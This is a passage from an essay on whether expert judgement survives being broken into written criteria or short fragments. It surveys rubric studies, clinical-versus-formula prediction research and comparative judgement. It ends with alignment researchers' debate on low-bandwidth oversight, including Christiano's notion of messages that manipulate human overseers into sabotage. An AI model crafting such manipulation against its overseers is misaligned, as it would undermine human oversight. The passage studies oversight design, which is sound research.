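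The correction matters more in other tasks. Spangher and colleagues applied it to thirteen, and the full model stayed ahead of the written criteria in only three, one of them by 0.005. For acceptance at a large AI conference, the model's score fell from 0.777 to 0.654, below the criteria's 0.668. The features removed for that task included grammatical slips and a link to public code in the abstract. They consider the ten results where the model did not stay ahead uninformative, because the correction also removes real differences in quality. That is reasonable, but their evidence for a gap in every field then comes largely from scores that may depend on such features.

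### Differences between fields

They estimate that written criteria capture at least 85 per cent of the predictable preference in programming, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 per cent in humour, creative writing and peer review. They had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words, but it scored highest in the second group. Programs did much worse than written criteria on humour, so the qualities of a good joke are easier to describe than to check mechanically.

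These figures summarise whole fields, and single tasks vary more:

| What the predictors had to guess | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Share the criteria capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes on short stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of research papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Code changes that maintainers accepted | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Upvotes on jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
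| Public comments that an agency answered | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Accepted answers to mathematics questions | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |
| Very short stories on an annual "Top 50" list | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | All |

In fiction, the criteria miss a large part of what crowds of readers upvote but nothing measurable of what the editors of a best-of list choose. Across the 28 tasks that had a full model, expert selections were the most articulable and community votes the least. The part that the criteria miss also tended to grow with the number of people behind each verdict (correlation 0.46). Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by taking part in a group. But they concede in an appendix that the correlation mostly repeats the difference between kinds of verdict, because one person accepts an answer, about four reviewers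 score a paper, and a crowd votes on a story. For upvotes and citations, the number of people is also what the model has to predict.

Another of their tests suggests that missing information explains some of the gap. For each text, they gave the criteria-based model the outcomes of the most similar texts in the training data. This closed 46 per cent of the gap for citations but only 12 per cent for story upvotes. So nearly half of what the criteria missed about citations was something like knowing which topics other researchers were citing, which a newcomer could look up.

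Spangher and colleagues also noticed that the unarticulated share was larger when people judged a whole composition, such as a paper or a story (30 per cent on average), than when they judged a response to something already posed, such as a question or a proposed regulation (13 per cent). Leaf claims are more like the responses, since a judge usually meets them as answers to a specific question. But the researchers drew this distinction after seeing the results and present it as a description of their sample.

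### Attempts to close the gap

A gap could arise because the list of criteria was too short. For the stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at about 0.668. To estimate what longer searches would find, Spangher and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. If the latest round of searching raised the score by *G*, and a share *μ* of the criteria it proposed were new, then

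value of the criteria not yet found ≤ *G* × *μ* / (1 − *μ*)

For example, if a round adds 0.01 and 40 per cent of its proposals are new, at most about 0.007 remains to be found. The formula assumes that the most valuable criteria tend to be found first. For some tasks the bound was too high to be conclusive. In predicting which papers a conference selects for a talk or spotlight, undiscovered criteria might add up to 0.086, which is more than the entire gap of 0.050.

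Poorly worded criteria or weak judges could also produce a gap. Rewriting each criterion's instructions until further changes stopped helping added at most 0.05, and the researchers estimated that an ideal judge would add at most 0.031. Both are well below the 0.127 gap for the stories but above the 0.012 gap for accepted mathematics answers, so the smallest gaps may not be real.

The full model's advantage does not seem to come from combining the same criteria better. Other ways of combining them made no difference, and the criterion scores could not reproduce the full model's ranking of the stories. Adding only the part of the full model's score that the criteria failed to reproduce raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.773. Using separate models for different genres hardly changed the gap. On the five tasks that allowed the comparison, the gap was no larger for texts that Llama could have seen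 before this training.

No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, so the most important test is missing. Spangher and colleagues accept that a handwritten rubric might capture what theirs did not. They did ask two people what the texts with the largest gaps had in common, and the answers included clear writing, a twist, and novelty of concept or style. The two could spot and name these qualities but often struggled to describe them further. Novelty also depends on what else a reader has read, so a judge who knows few stories cannot apply it, however good the definition.

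### Popularity, whole texts and a small model

The verdicts record what people chose, not what is true, so none of this measures how often people misjudge isolated claims. In mathematics, programs that check correctness barely predicted which answer the asker would accept (AUC of at most 0.55).

The judge who applied each criterion had read the whole text. One of the strongest criteria for stories is whether "micro-tension keeps pages turning", which nobody could assess from a single sentence. So the experiment tested what is lost when people turn a judgement into a list of criteria, not what is lost when a judge sees only one piece of the material. The second loss could be larger or smaller than the first.

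Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge. They ruled out some other explanations for the gap, but what remains is still defined by the success of one trained model and the failure of another. The successful model, which has eight billion parameters, learned from texts and verdicts what the criteria missed, so a preference that nobody has stated can still be learned from examples.

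An overseer might therefore train a judge on an expert's past verdicts instead of asking her to write down her criteria. When the two models favoured different research papers, the full model chose the more highly cited one 4.4 times as often as the other model did. When they favoured different mathematics answers, it chose the accepted one only 1.4 times as often. But such training needs a great many verdicts (the stories supplied about 77,000 examples), and the trained judge returns a score without reasons, so a debater who thinks the score is wrong has no step to dispute.

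### Lawyers with and without a checklist

Human judges who share written criteria can still disagree about how to apply them. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors applying the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time. The inspectors came to agree more by reviewing one another's work, not by receiving more rules.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, compared checklist scores with overall verdicts from the same group of professionals. They took 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting arguments against a brief, and varied an AI model's instructions to produce work at three levels of quality. 51 practising lawyers judged the results. On some tasks, a lawyer scored each piece against a checklist that legal experts had written and other experts had reviewed. On others, the lawyer chose the better of two pieces.

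Comparisons matched the intended order of the three levels far more closely than checklists did. When Yang and colleagues pooled the verdicts on each task and ranked the levels, the average correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for checklists. Comparisons also took less time, with a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for checklists.

Single judgements differed much less. A lawyer comparing two pieces preferred the one from the higher level 66.9 per cent of the time, while that piece scored higher on the checklist 54.2 per cent of the time. Pooling judgements magnifies such a difference. Each pair of levels received about 17 comparisons per task, and a majority of 17 independent judges is right about 93 per cent of the time if each judge is right 67 per cent of the time, but only about 64 per cent of the time if each is right 54 per cent of the time.

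Yang and colleagues think the checklists may have missed something lawyers recognise but cannot list, though their results don't establish this. The better work was usually longer, and in a follow-up that reversed which piece was longer, they estimated that length accounted for about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing. Without that share, the lawyers would be correct roughly 56 per cent of the time, hardly better than the checklist. This adjustment may understate the lawyers' ability, since careful legal work often needs more words, and the checklist scores may also partly reflect length.

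The lawyers without a checklist also had an easier task, because they always compared two pieces, and people often find comparing two things easier than scoring one alone. The most senior lawyers gained least from dropping the checklist, though they would probably have gained most if it suppressed judgement built up over years of practice. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, reports that on American law exams, a language model that compared pairs of answers using the rubric did about as well as one that scored answers singly.

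*SoK* also describes a Thai bar exam on which three examiners read the same answer differently because the grading regulation did not cover the point. Of 26 language models that graded it, 22 came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, although it was defensible. When a written rule leaves a case open, agreement with most experts shows only which reading is more common among them.

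### Where written criteria do well

Some evidence favours itemised criteria. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared an AI judge that gave health advice an overall score based on general principles with one that answered a series of narrow yes-or-no questions. The narrow questions raised agreement with six clinical experts from 0.291 to 0.876, where 1 is perfect agreement. Splitting up an AI judge's task can therefore bring it closer to experts, but this result doesn't show that the questions contain everything the experts know.

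Exams with an official answer are easier still. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the official answer alone gave judges almost the same consistency as the full rubric (0.888 against 0.880), so the detailed criteria added little. By contrast, the judges placed six writers' essays within 0.04 of one another whether they had a 26-level rubric, only a key or nothing. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM-as-Judge in Education* that experienced teachers form an impression of the argument and the quality of reasoning before they apply formal criteria. They did not measure this, and their own rubric-based program gave marks comparable to human tutors' in a preliminary evaluation.

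Partial credit can mislead when the final result is either right or wrong. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) evaluated 770 attempts by AI systems at long biological analyses, scoring the steps against a rubric and checking the end result. About 94 per cent earned some credit on the rubric. Attempts with very high rubric scores reached correct results more often, but small and moderate differences in score did not reliably indicate which analysis was scientifically better.

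A list of criteria can also reward good work on the wrong problem. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested AI models on 223 professional tasks in which the obvious reading of the situation was wrong. In one, a manager wants a performance plan for an employee who, according to the files, is a protected whistleblower. The material contained every fact needed, but the best of 16 models recognised the real problem in only 27.9 per cent of tasks. Models that missed it still met about half of the remaining criteria, because their answers were thorough and well organised. Maloo's rubric deals with this by making certain criteria mandatory, and failing any one reduces the score to zero.

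In each task, the decisive consideration was therefore easy to write down as a criterion only for someone who already understood the case. A checklist for reviewing the empty-list claim could include "looks for callers whose names the program assembles while running". A stranger could apply that item, but the checklist's author would probably have included it only if they already knew about the nightly report.

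## Are experts' whole-case judgements better than judgements assembled from parts?

A checklist that leaves out the maintainer's unease about one caller loses something useful only if her unease tends to be right. Psychologists have tested the judgement of other professionals in this way since the 1920s. An expert studies a whole case, such as a patient's file, and makes an overall prediction. The researchers then compare its accuracy with that of a formula that combines separate facts from the same file. They call the expert's method clinical and the formula's mechanical.

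### Formulas and clinicians

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early comparisons of clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He counted 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly they were chosen. He concluded that the formula did about as well as the clinician or better in all but one (reproduced in Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). Grove and Meehl (1996) say in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that even the exception was a tie, because the original statistics were inflated. Nearly all of these studies tested predictions of success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis.

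In one study, counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students. They had test scores, an eight-page form about each student's life, an interviewer's notes and an interview of their own. A clerk made predictions using a formula with two inputs, the student's rank at school and score on an aptitude test. Despite their extra information, the counsellors predicted no better than the clerk. Their predictions correlated with grades at 0.35 for men and 0.69 for women, compared with 0.45 and 0.70 for the clerk's.

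*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour, which contained 617 comparisons of clinicians with formulas. It represented each study by its median comparison and counted a difference in accuracy only if it was big enough to matter, such as 60 per cent correct against 50. Formulas did better in 64 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and the other 64 were ties. On average, formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. When the comparison was chosen in other ways, formulas did better in as few as 33 per cent of studies and clinicians in as many as 16 per cent.

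Grove and colleagues had hoped to find fields in which clinicians do better, but the eight studies that favoured clinicians had no field, profession or other obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attributed these results to chance and to the extra information that clinicians often had. Clinicians' years of experience also made little difference. The 64 ties show that experts' overall impressions were often as good as the formula, but someone with only the parts and a rule for combining them would usually have done at least as well as the experts.

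### Broken legs

Meehl also described a case in which we should trust the expert over the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday. Somebody who knows the professor has just broken his leg should disregard the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, just as no general checklist for reviewing code would mention the nightly report. In both cases a single fact outweighs everything else, and a person who knows the whole case may be the only one to notice it.

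Experts who are free to override a formula, however, tend to see exceptions where there are none. Pollock reproduces Meehl's account of fourteen counsellors who predicted the grades of 543 students. When counsellors adjusted the formula's predictions, they tended to make them less accurate, though the difference was only of borderline statistical significance. Counsellors who predicted badly on their own did as well as the good ones once they could use the formula's table.

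An overseer could ask anyone who overrides a formula to name the relevant fact it missed. The maintainer could name the nightly report, and a stranger could then confirm that it calls the function. But she could not name such a fact for a hunch she cannot explain, so the rule would discard good hunches along with bad ones. The overseer therefore needs to know how often such hunches are right.

### Pathologists and Hodgkin's disease

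Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study is the closest human parallel to judging leaf claims. Three pathologists looked at biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated how much they saw of each of nine features, and how severe the disease was overall. All the patients had since died, so Einhorn knew how long each had lived.

A good rating of severity should be higher for patients who died sooner. Instead, as Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports, the correlations between severity and survival were all virtually zero, and some had the wrong sign. The same doctors' ratings of the separate features did predict survival when Einhorn combined them by regression. In its simplest form this means

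predicted survival = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₉x₉

where each *x* is a pathologist's rating of one feature, and the computer chooses the weights *b* that best fit the survival times.

An overall judgement can be useless even when it is based on useful features. Suppose two uncorrelated features have the same variance across patients, and one has a correlation of −0.3 with survival and the other +0.3. A pathologist observes both accurately but mistakes the second for a sign of severe disease, like the first. He will in effect add them, and the sum has a correlation with survival of (−0.3 + 0.3)/√2 = 0. If he subtracted the second from the first, the correlation would be (−0.3 − 0.3)/√2, or about −0.42.

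Einhorn's comparison was slightly uneven, because the regression's weights were fitted to the survival times, which the pathologists did not have. The pathologists were also rating severity rather than predicting survival time. But formulas can do well without being fitted to outcomes. Dawes used a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college to predict how the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students. With equal weights, the three measures together had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty's ratings. The admissions committee's average opinion had a correlation of only 0.19, although Dawes could make that comparison for just 23 students.

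Equal weighting requires people to know which facts matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thought experts were good at this and "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". Meehl had come across the same pattern in 1954. Skilled readers of interview records rated specific factors in each case, and a crude index of those ratings correlated 0.52 with the clients' later progress in 47 new cases. The same readers' overall predictions had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another.

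Two later experiments support him. Dana and Thomas (2006), in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*, found that holistic predictions were less accurate than smaller judgements made by similar judges and combined by a rule. They also found that formulas built only from clinicians' guesses about what predicts what could perform well compared with formulas fitted to data. So a clinician's beliefs about how much weight each factor deserves can be useful in a formula even when she applies them badly herself.

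### A model of the judge

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) fitted formulas to experts' judgements instead of to outcomes. Each of 29 clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients as more or less likely to be psychotic rather than neurotic, seeing only the patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to that psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. He then checked both the ratings and the models against those diagnoses.

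In Goldberg's study, 86 per cent of the models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists, so the gain was consistent but small. When Goldberg built each model from only a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, the model was still more accurate than its psychologist 72 per cent of the time.

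Goldberg explained the result with an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into two parts:

accuracy of judge = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

accuracy of model = G × Rₑ

Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis (0.46 here). Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings (0.77 for the typical judge). G is the correlation between those two sums (0.68). C is how well the judge predicts the part of the diagnosis that no weighted sum predicts (0.08).

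With these averages, the model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The judge keeps only 77 per cent of that, which is 0.24, and gains 0.05 from the second term. The total of 0.29 is close to the measured 0.28. The typical psychologist therefore lost about 0.07, much of it by rating similar profiles differently from one day to the next, and won back about 0.05 by noticing patterns that a weighted sum cannot express. That 0.05 is the best candidate in these data for a grasp of the whole. (Some of it might still be statable, as a rule such as "a high score here matters only if that one is low".)

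Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists is another way to remove the inconsistency. The average reached 0.35, and a model of the average reached 0.33. With the day-to-day errors mostly cancelled out, the whole-case judgement did slightly better than the weighted sum. Goldberg thought that pooling might in general improve accuracy more than modelling does, but pooling takes a lot of work because every expert has to judge every case.

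A 2016 meta-analysis by Esther Kaufmann and Werner Wittmann confirmed that models of judges do better than the judges, and found no clear evidence that this depends on whether the judges are experts or novices. In 1979 Dawes knew of one published exception, a study by Robert Libby. Libby had asked 43 loan officers to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios the officers had requested. The officers were right about 74 per cent of the firms and their models about 72 per cent, and 77 per cent of the officers beat their models. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, some of which had extreme values, and rebuilt the models, after which 72 per cent of them did better than the officers they were based on.

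### Fireground commanders

Gary Klein reached a more favourable view of intuition by studying people at work. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed experienced commanders of fire crews about 156 decisions. In over 80 per cent, the commander had recognised a familiar type of situation and seen at once what to do. Fewer than 12 per cent showed any sign that the commander had compared options. Commanders often tested their first plan by imagining how it would go, and changed it if they foresaw trouble.

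Klein's best-known case concerns a lieutenant whose crew was spraying what seemed to be a kitchen fire. He felt uneasy and ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire had been in the basement. The lieutenant credited a sixth sense. When Klein questioned him, it emerged that the room had been too hot for a small kitchen fire, the fire had not responded to water as expected, and it had been strangely quiet because the floor muffled the sound. Klein's colleagues also interviewed nurses who had recognised infections in premature babies before the blood tests came back positive.

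These interviews are good evidence of how experts decide, but little evidence of how often they are right. People remember the time they left before a floor collapsed better than the times they left and nothing happened. Klein had no count of false alarms. He also had no formula to compare with the commanders' judgements, since nobody had coded the features of the fires in advance, and a commander had to act within a minute or so. Chess offers a better test, because strong players can score each move. Klein and others found in 1995 that the first move a skilled player thought of was usually a good one.

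Dawes also used chess to make the opposite case. He wrote that a grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert but knows which ones to look at. He took this to show that the skill lies in coding the position, whereas Klein thought that coding the position was nearly the same as making the decision. Someone who recognises that a fire is below the floor has little left to combine, but the pathologists had to combine nine ratings into one opinion about the patient's future, which the slide did not show.

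### Regular environments and prompt feedback

Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of intuition, spent several years trying to settle their differences. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the cues available to the expert reliably predict what happens later, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

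A regular environment may still be uncertain. Poker players can develop sound intuitions even though they often lose, because the odds are stable. When cues predict the outcome only weakly, people rarely find them or use them consistently, and a formula does better. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can feel sure about a coherent story in a field that has no regularities to learn.

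The conditions apply to tasks rather than professions, so an expert may deserve trust on one claim and not on the next. Kahneman later contrasted anaesthetists, who soon see the effect of what they do, with radiologists, who learn little about the accuracy of their diagnoses or the disease they miss. The table applies the conditions to some claims that a judge might meet:

| Claim | Are the cues regular? | Does the expert get prompt, clear feedback? | What an unexplained verdict is worth |
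|---|---|---|---|
| It will rain here tomorrow | Yes | Yes, the next day | A lot |
| This caller may pass an empty list | Mostly, within one program | Only when a fault causes a crash and someone traces it | Something, from a person who has long maintained that program |
| This mammogram looks abnormal | Yes, but weakly at a glance | Late, and often not at all for missed cancers | As much as a measured record supports |
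| This published result will hold up when others repeat it | Partly | Rarely, since few results are repeated | Something, especially if several experts agree |
| This government will fall within ten years | Hardly | Years later, for very few cases | Little |
| This new method will work on systems much larger than any yet built | Unknown | None until someone builds one | Little |

Expert forecasts vary widely in accuracy. Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of political and economic predictions from 284 experts over about two decades, and simple extrapolations of past trends did better than the average expert. Weather forecasters, by contrast, make daily predictions about one region, and their stated probabilities of rain closely match how often it rains.

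Experts' judgements of claims about new research also vary in reliability. In projects that repeated 103 published findings, mostly from psychology and economics, researchers trading bets beforehand correctly predicted 73 per cent of the outcomes. But those findings resembled many earlier ones, and the betting pooled several people's knowledge. A claim that a novel line of research will succeed has few precedents, and by the time anyone knows the answer, the expert may have forgotten why she believed it. A judge has no good reason to expect her feeling about such a claim to be better than his own. The same expert may deserve much more trust about whether a step in a proof follows, if colleagues have corrected her on such questions thousands of times.

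### The skill that goes into the parts

None of the studies in which judgements assembled from parts beat whole-case judgements used laymen to judge the parts. In Einhorn's study, trained pathologists rated the features. Holman, Matz and colleagues (1983), in *Inter-observer variation in the histopathological reporting of Hodgkin's disease*, measured how far nine pathologists agreed about such features. The pathologists had comparatively little difficulty with nodules and with lacunar cells (cells that seem to sit in an empty space), but agreed less well about some other features. A layman asked to judge the claim "this slide contains lacunar cells" would first have to learn to recognise them.

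Some parts are hardly easier to judge than the whole case. Grove and Meehl describe a scale from 1941 for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its author set the weights of its 30 items by judgement. The scale put about 81 per cent of 343 patients in the correct one of five categories, while the psychiatrists put about 45 per cent in the correct one. But the items included whether a patient's character was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic", which only someone who knew the psychiatry of the day well could have answered. The formula therefore replaced the psychiatrists' final step but still relied on their impressions of the patient.

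The raters also usually knew the whole case. A pathologist who counts cells of one type can see the tissue around them and knows that the patient has Hodgkin's disease. An interviewer who rates a candidate's sense of responsibility has just spent an hour with him. Each rating gets its own number, but someone judging an isolated leaf claim doesn't have the rest of the slide or the interview. Einhorn's result is therefore evidence that people combine their observations badly, but it doesn't show whether they could have made those observations from fragments.

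The accuracy of a judgement assembled from parts also depends on how the parts are combined. In a weighted sum, independent errors partly cancel, so the average of ten equally weighted ratings has about a third of the error of a single rating. But many arguments hold only if every part is true. A judge who is right about each of ten such parts 95 per cent of the time, independently, is right about all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. The success of weighted sums in predicting grades or survival therefore does not carry over to a claim that fails if one caller is missing from a list.

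Some evidence also suggests that the overall impression contains information that the parts lack. In *Making decisions from an interview*, Ganzach, Kluger and Klayman (2000) used a large database of structured interviews and found that a mechanical combination of interviewers' ratings on separate dimensions predicted better than their overall judgement, but that combining both was most accurate. Kahneman had seen something similar as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He had interviewers rate recruits on six traits, one at a time, then close their eyes and give an overall score. That score predicted performance as well as the sum of the six did. Perhaps rating the traits first made interviewers form their overall impression more carefully. If so, an overseer should ask for an expert's general opinion last and count it as one more item.

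### Which of two is better

Comparative judgement uses an expert's overall impression without asking her to explain it or put a number on it. She sees two pieces of work, such as two essays, and says only which is better. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone developed the theory in 1927, and examiners now use it for schoolwork that is hard to mark by a scheme. Many judges each compare many pairs, and a computer finds the quality scores that best explain their choices. In the usual model, if two pieces have scores *a* and *b*,

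P(the first is preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Judges prefer a piece with a one-point lead over another 73 per cent of the time, and one with a two-point lead 88 per cent of the time. A judge's strictness doesn't affect the results, because she chooses between pieces instead of marking them, and her occasional mistakes matter little among hundreds of other choices.

The usual measure of reliability is the share of the variation in the final scores that is not estimation error. San Verhavert and colleagues pooled 49 such assessments in 2019 and found that a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons for each piece of work, and 0.90 took 26 to 37. Since every comparison covers two pieces, 100 essays would need 500 to 700 comparisons to reach 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 to reach 0.90. Tom Bramley showed in simulations that the measure comes out too high when the computer picks pairs during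 the assessment by matching pieces that so far seem close in quality.

A reliability of 0.90 means that other judges from the same pool would produce almost the same order. The order could still be wrong, because 29 psychologists who share a mistaken theory would also agree with one another. The lawyers who ranked legal work more accurately by comparison than by checklist may have been partly rewarding length. Kahneman and Klein's conditions therefore apply to these judgements too, unless someone can compare the order with known outcomes.

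Comparing pairs has a narrower use for leaf claims, because a claim about an empty list, for example, is either true or false and has no natural counterpart to compare it with. An overseer could still ask the maintainer which of two callers worries her more, and spend the available checking time on the callers she most often picks. The maintainer would not have to state her reasons, but she would have to know the program and look at both callers, just as examiners have to read both essays.

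## Can many short judgements rebuild knowledge that no single judge holds?

Some researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) have proposed a form of oversight in which nobody may read as much at once as an examiner comparing two essays. Mostly between 2018 and 2020, in blog posts and comments, they debated whether many people who each see a fragment could do the work of one person who sees everything. They usually had in mind a system that solves hard problems, such as inventing an algorithm. Judging a claim is a narrower task, and several of their arguments lead to different conclusions when applied to it.

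### Less room for manipulation

In low-bandwidth oversight, each human sees only a small, restricted input and never the whole task. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original papers on debate and iterated amplification, proposed it in *Universality and Security Amplification* as a defence against "attacks", messages that manipulate a person into no longer cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Asking more people does not help if they all think alike, because an argument that persuades one will persuade the rest. A very short message leaves less room for such an argument, and if there are few enough possible messages, testers can search them for attacks beforehand.

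Christiano roughly estimated how many questions people could test for attacks. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, writes about 200,000 a year, so ten people write 2 million. He guessed that people looking for dangerous questions on purpose would find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. He therefore thought it easy to test whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contain an attack. He felt fairly safe with that many questions and unsafe with 10³⁰, and did not know where in between the attacks would start.

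Low-bandwidth oversight gives each judge a tiny input. Picking out one of 10⁸ equally likely questions takes about 27 bits, and one of 10³⁰ takes about 100. A word from a vocabulary of 10,000 takes about 13 bits, so a judge may see between two and seven unpredictable words, or somewhat more if they form ordinary sentences. "This function never receives an empty list" has seven words. Adding the callers, the filter and the new customer would make the claim far too long. This rules out the most obvious remedy for missing context, which is to write it into the claim.

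Christiano's argument also requires that large questions break down into simpler ones. He defined the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

where µ(Q) is the probability that a certain random procedure comes up with Q. Half of the time, this procedure picks a random larger question and then one of the N smaller questions that arise in answering it. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are the larger questions that lead to a smaller question Q′, then

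µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

Suppose N is 16 and the larger questions that could lead to Q′ are equally likely. If there are more than 32 of them, Q′ must be simpler than they are. Since 32 is 2⁵, a smaller question has to discard about five bits of information about the question it came from. "When did this happen?" easily does so, because it could come from many larger questions, such as whether an event caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu.

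Christiano was sure that someone would have to replace this definition with a better one, but it clearly shows that he wanted judges not to know the context. The context still exists elsewhere in the system. A judge may receive a reference to a long document and pass it on unopened to helpers who each look at a small part, so that nobody ever has the whole document in mind.

### A translator who may not read the sentence

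Wei Dai, a computer engineer and persistent critic of the proposal, objected that some skills cannot work this way. Someone who has learned French from thousands of sentences and their English translations may be able to use that knowledge only by reading a whole sentence and noticing which translation comes to mind. She cannot observe the process that produces the translation, so she cannot divide it among other people. Dai could think of only one way for people who see fragments to match a good translation program. They would have to carry out the program's calculations by hand, each acting as a "human neuron" and ignoring what they knew about the meanings of words.

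Christiano accepted that some human abilities do not break down into pieces, but proposed to keep breaking tasks down anyway. When the task is French translation, for example, the translations get worse as the pieces get smaller. Eventually the overseer, whom he called an "impoverished overseer", knows no French and can only recommend something like consulting a dictionary.

William Saunders, who named low-bandwidth oversight, pointed out that if there is a finite list of possible inputs, someone could write down the human's answer to each one and use the table instead of the human. The table would still contain some tacit knowledge. For example, a native speaker can say which of two words is ruder without being able to explain why, and she needs to see only those two words to answer. The table would leave out only what she would notice in a longer text.

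Dai's objection does prove a narrow limit. Suppose an expert's verdict depends on whether two marks at opposite edges of an image match. A judge who sees only one mark learns nothing about the verdict. Averaging a thousand such judges doesn't help, because the rule for combining independent patches of a mammogram then gives √n × 0 = 0. Two judges could describe their marks to a third, but only if somebody has already worked out that the marks need comparing. Until then, a crowd that sees only fragments cannot use the expert's skill, though it might still reach the right verdict in another way.

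For most leaf claims, the limit is less severe than the example suggests. In an ordinary debate, a bilingual judge can read a sentence and its translation and say whether they match. The problem returns when the material is too long for anyone to read, such as the design of a large program, or when the judge lacks the necessary skill.

### Twenty words, two readings

Christiano thought people could probably reproduce translation by answering explicit questions. They would first work out what a text means, then express that meaning in the other language. Along the way, they would ask whether a phrase is an idiom, how its meaning depends on its parts, and what surprising things would follow if it were true.

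Dai asked for a worked example and supplied a subtly ambiguous sentence about undisciplined schoolchildren, some of whom "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Christiano sketched a procedure that splits the words in two in every possible way. For each split, it lists the plausible meanings of both halves, then lists what each pair of meanings could mean together. He was not sure this would find the second reading without searching a very large database of sentences or explicitly searching for nearby meanings.

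He also said that carrying out the whole procedure would be exponentially slow. The sentence has 20 words, and there are about 1.8 billion ways to keep splitting it and its parts in two until only single words are left. But most of that work is repetition, which judges could avoid by looking up one another's answers. The sentence contains only 210 unbroken stretches of words, so they would have 210 phrases to interpret, each with perhaps several meanings.

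Dai then objected that a machine might find explicit linguistics harder to learn than translation itself. Programs had already learned to translate from pairs of sentences, but he knew of none that could use linguistics to do the same. Similarly, a program may learn to predict a molecule's property from past measurements long before it could learn the quantum mechanics that explains it. Christiano agreed that this was a general restriction on iterated amplification. He replied that, in the molecule example, the system could use whatever the rival program uses, even a rule of thumb that works for no visible reason, but someone would then have to argue separately that the rule is safe.

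If a rule of thumb for judging claims has a good record, an overseer can check that record, so I doubt either drawback would be decisive. Dai's points about mistakes seem more serious.

Someone debugging translation software checks whether the output of one part looks sensible and traces the fault if it doesn't. This takes a feel for the language, which judges who see only fragments cannot use. If linguists are all wrong about some concept, every judge will repeat the error, so asking more judges will not expose it.

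Saunders suggested working backwards from a known correct answer, asking at each step which smaller answer would have had to be different. That helps afterwards, but someone judging a new claim does not have the correct answer yet. If forty judges each clear one caller and the system concludes that the function never receives an empty list, the maintainer may say that this can't be right, and only then remember the new customer. Low-bandwidth oversight loses the maintainer's check on the final conclusion.

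### Relearning from records

Christiano conceded that a trained ability of this kind is out of reach "except by redoing it from scratch". If it rests on facts about the world, people have to learn those facts from the world again. He did not regard this as fatal, because he was happy to discard what the first overseers knew as long as the system learned a good policy for turning data into behaviour and then received the data. His main concern was whether people who had never trained for a task would still be "universal", meaning that enough of them working together could become arbitrarily capable.

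For a judge, this reply works to the extent that the relevant facts were recorded. An archive of mammograms, with a note of who later developed cancer, contains much of what a radiologist learned from. The program's files contain the callers and the filter. But if nobody wrote down what happened on the new customer's first day, the maintainer's memory may be the only record, and discarding it would lose the fact permanently. A judge with one claim in front of him also doesn't have time to relearn the background, so somebody has to do it in advance.

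### Calculus in a day

Christiano next replied that people can distribute anything they can formalise. In his view, intuition lets someone quickly reach a conclusion that would take a long time to reach formally, and a large group can take that time.

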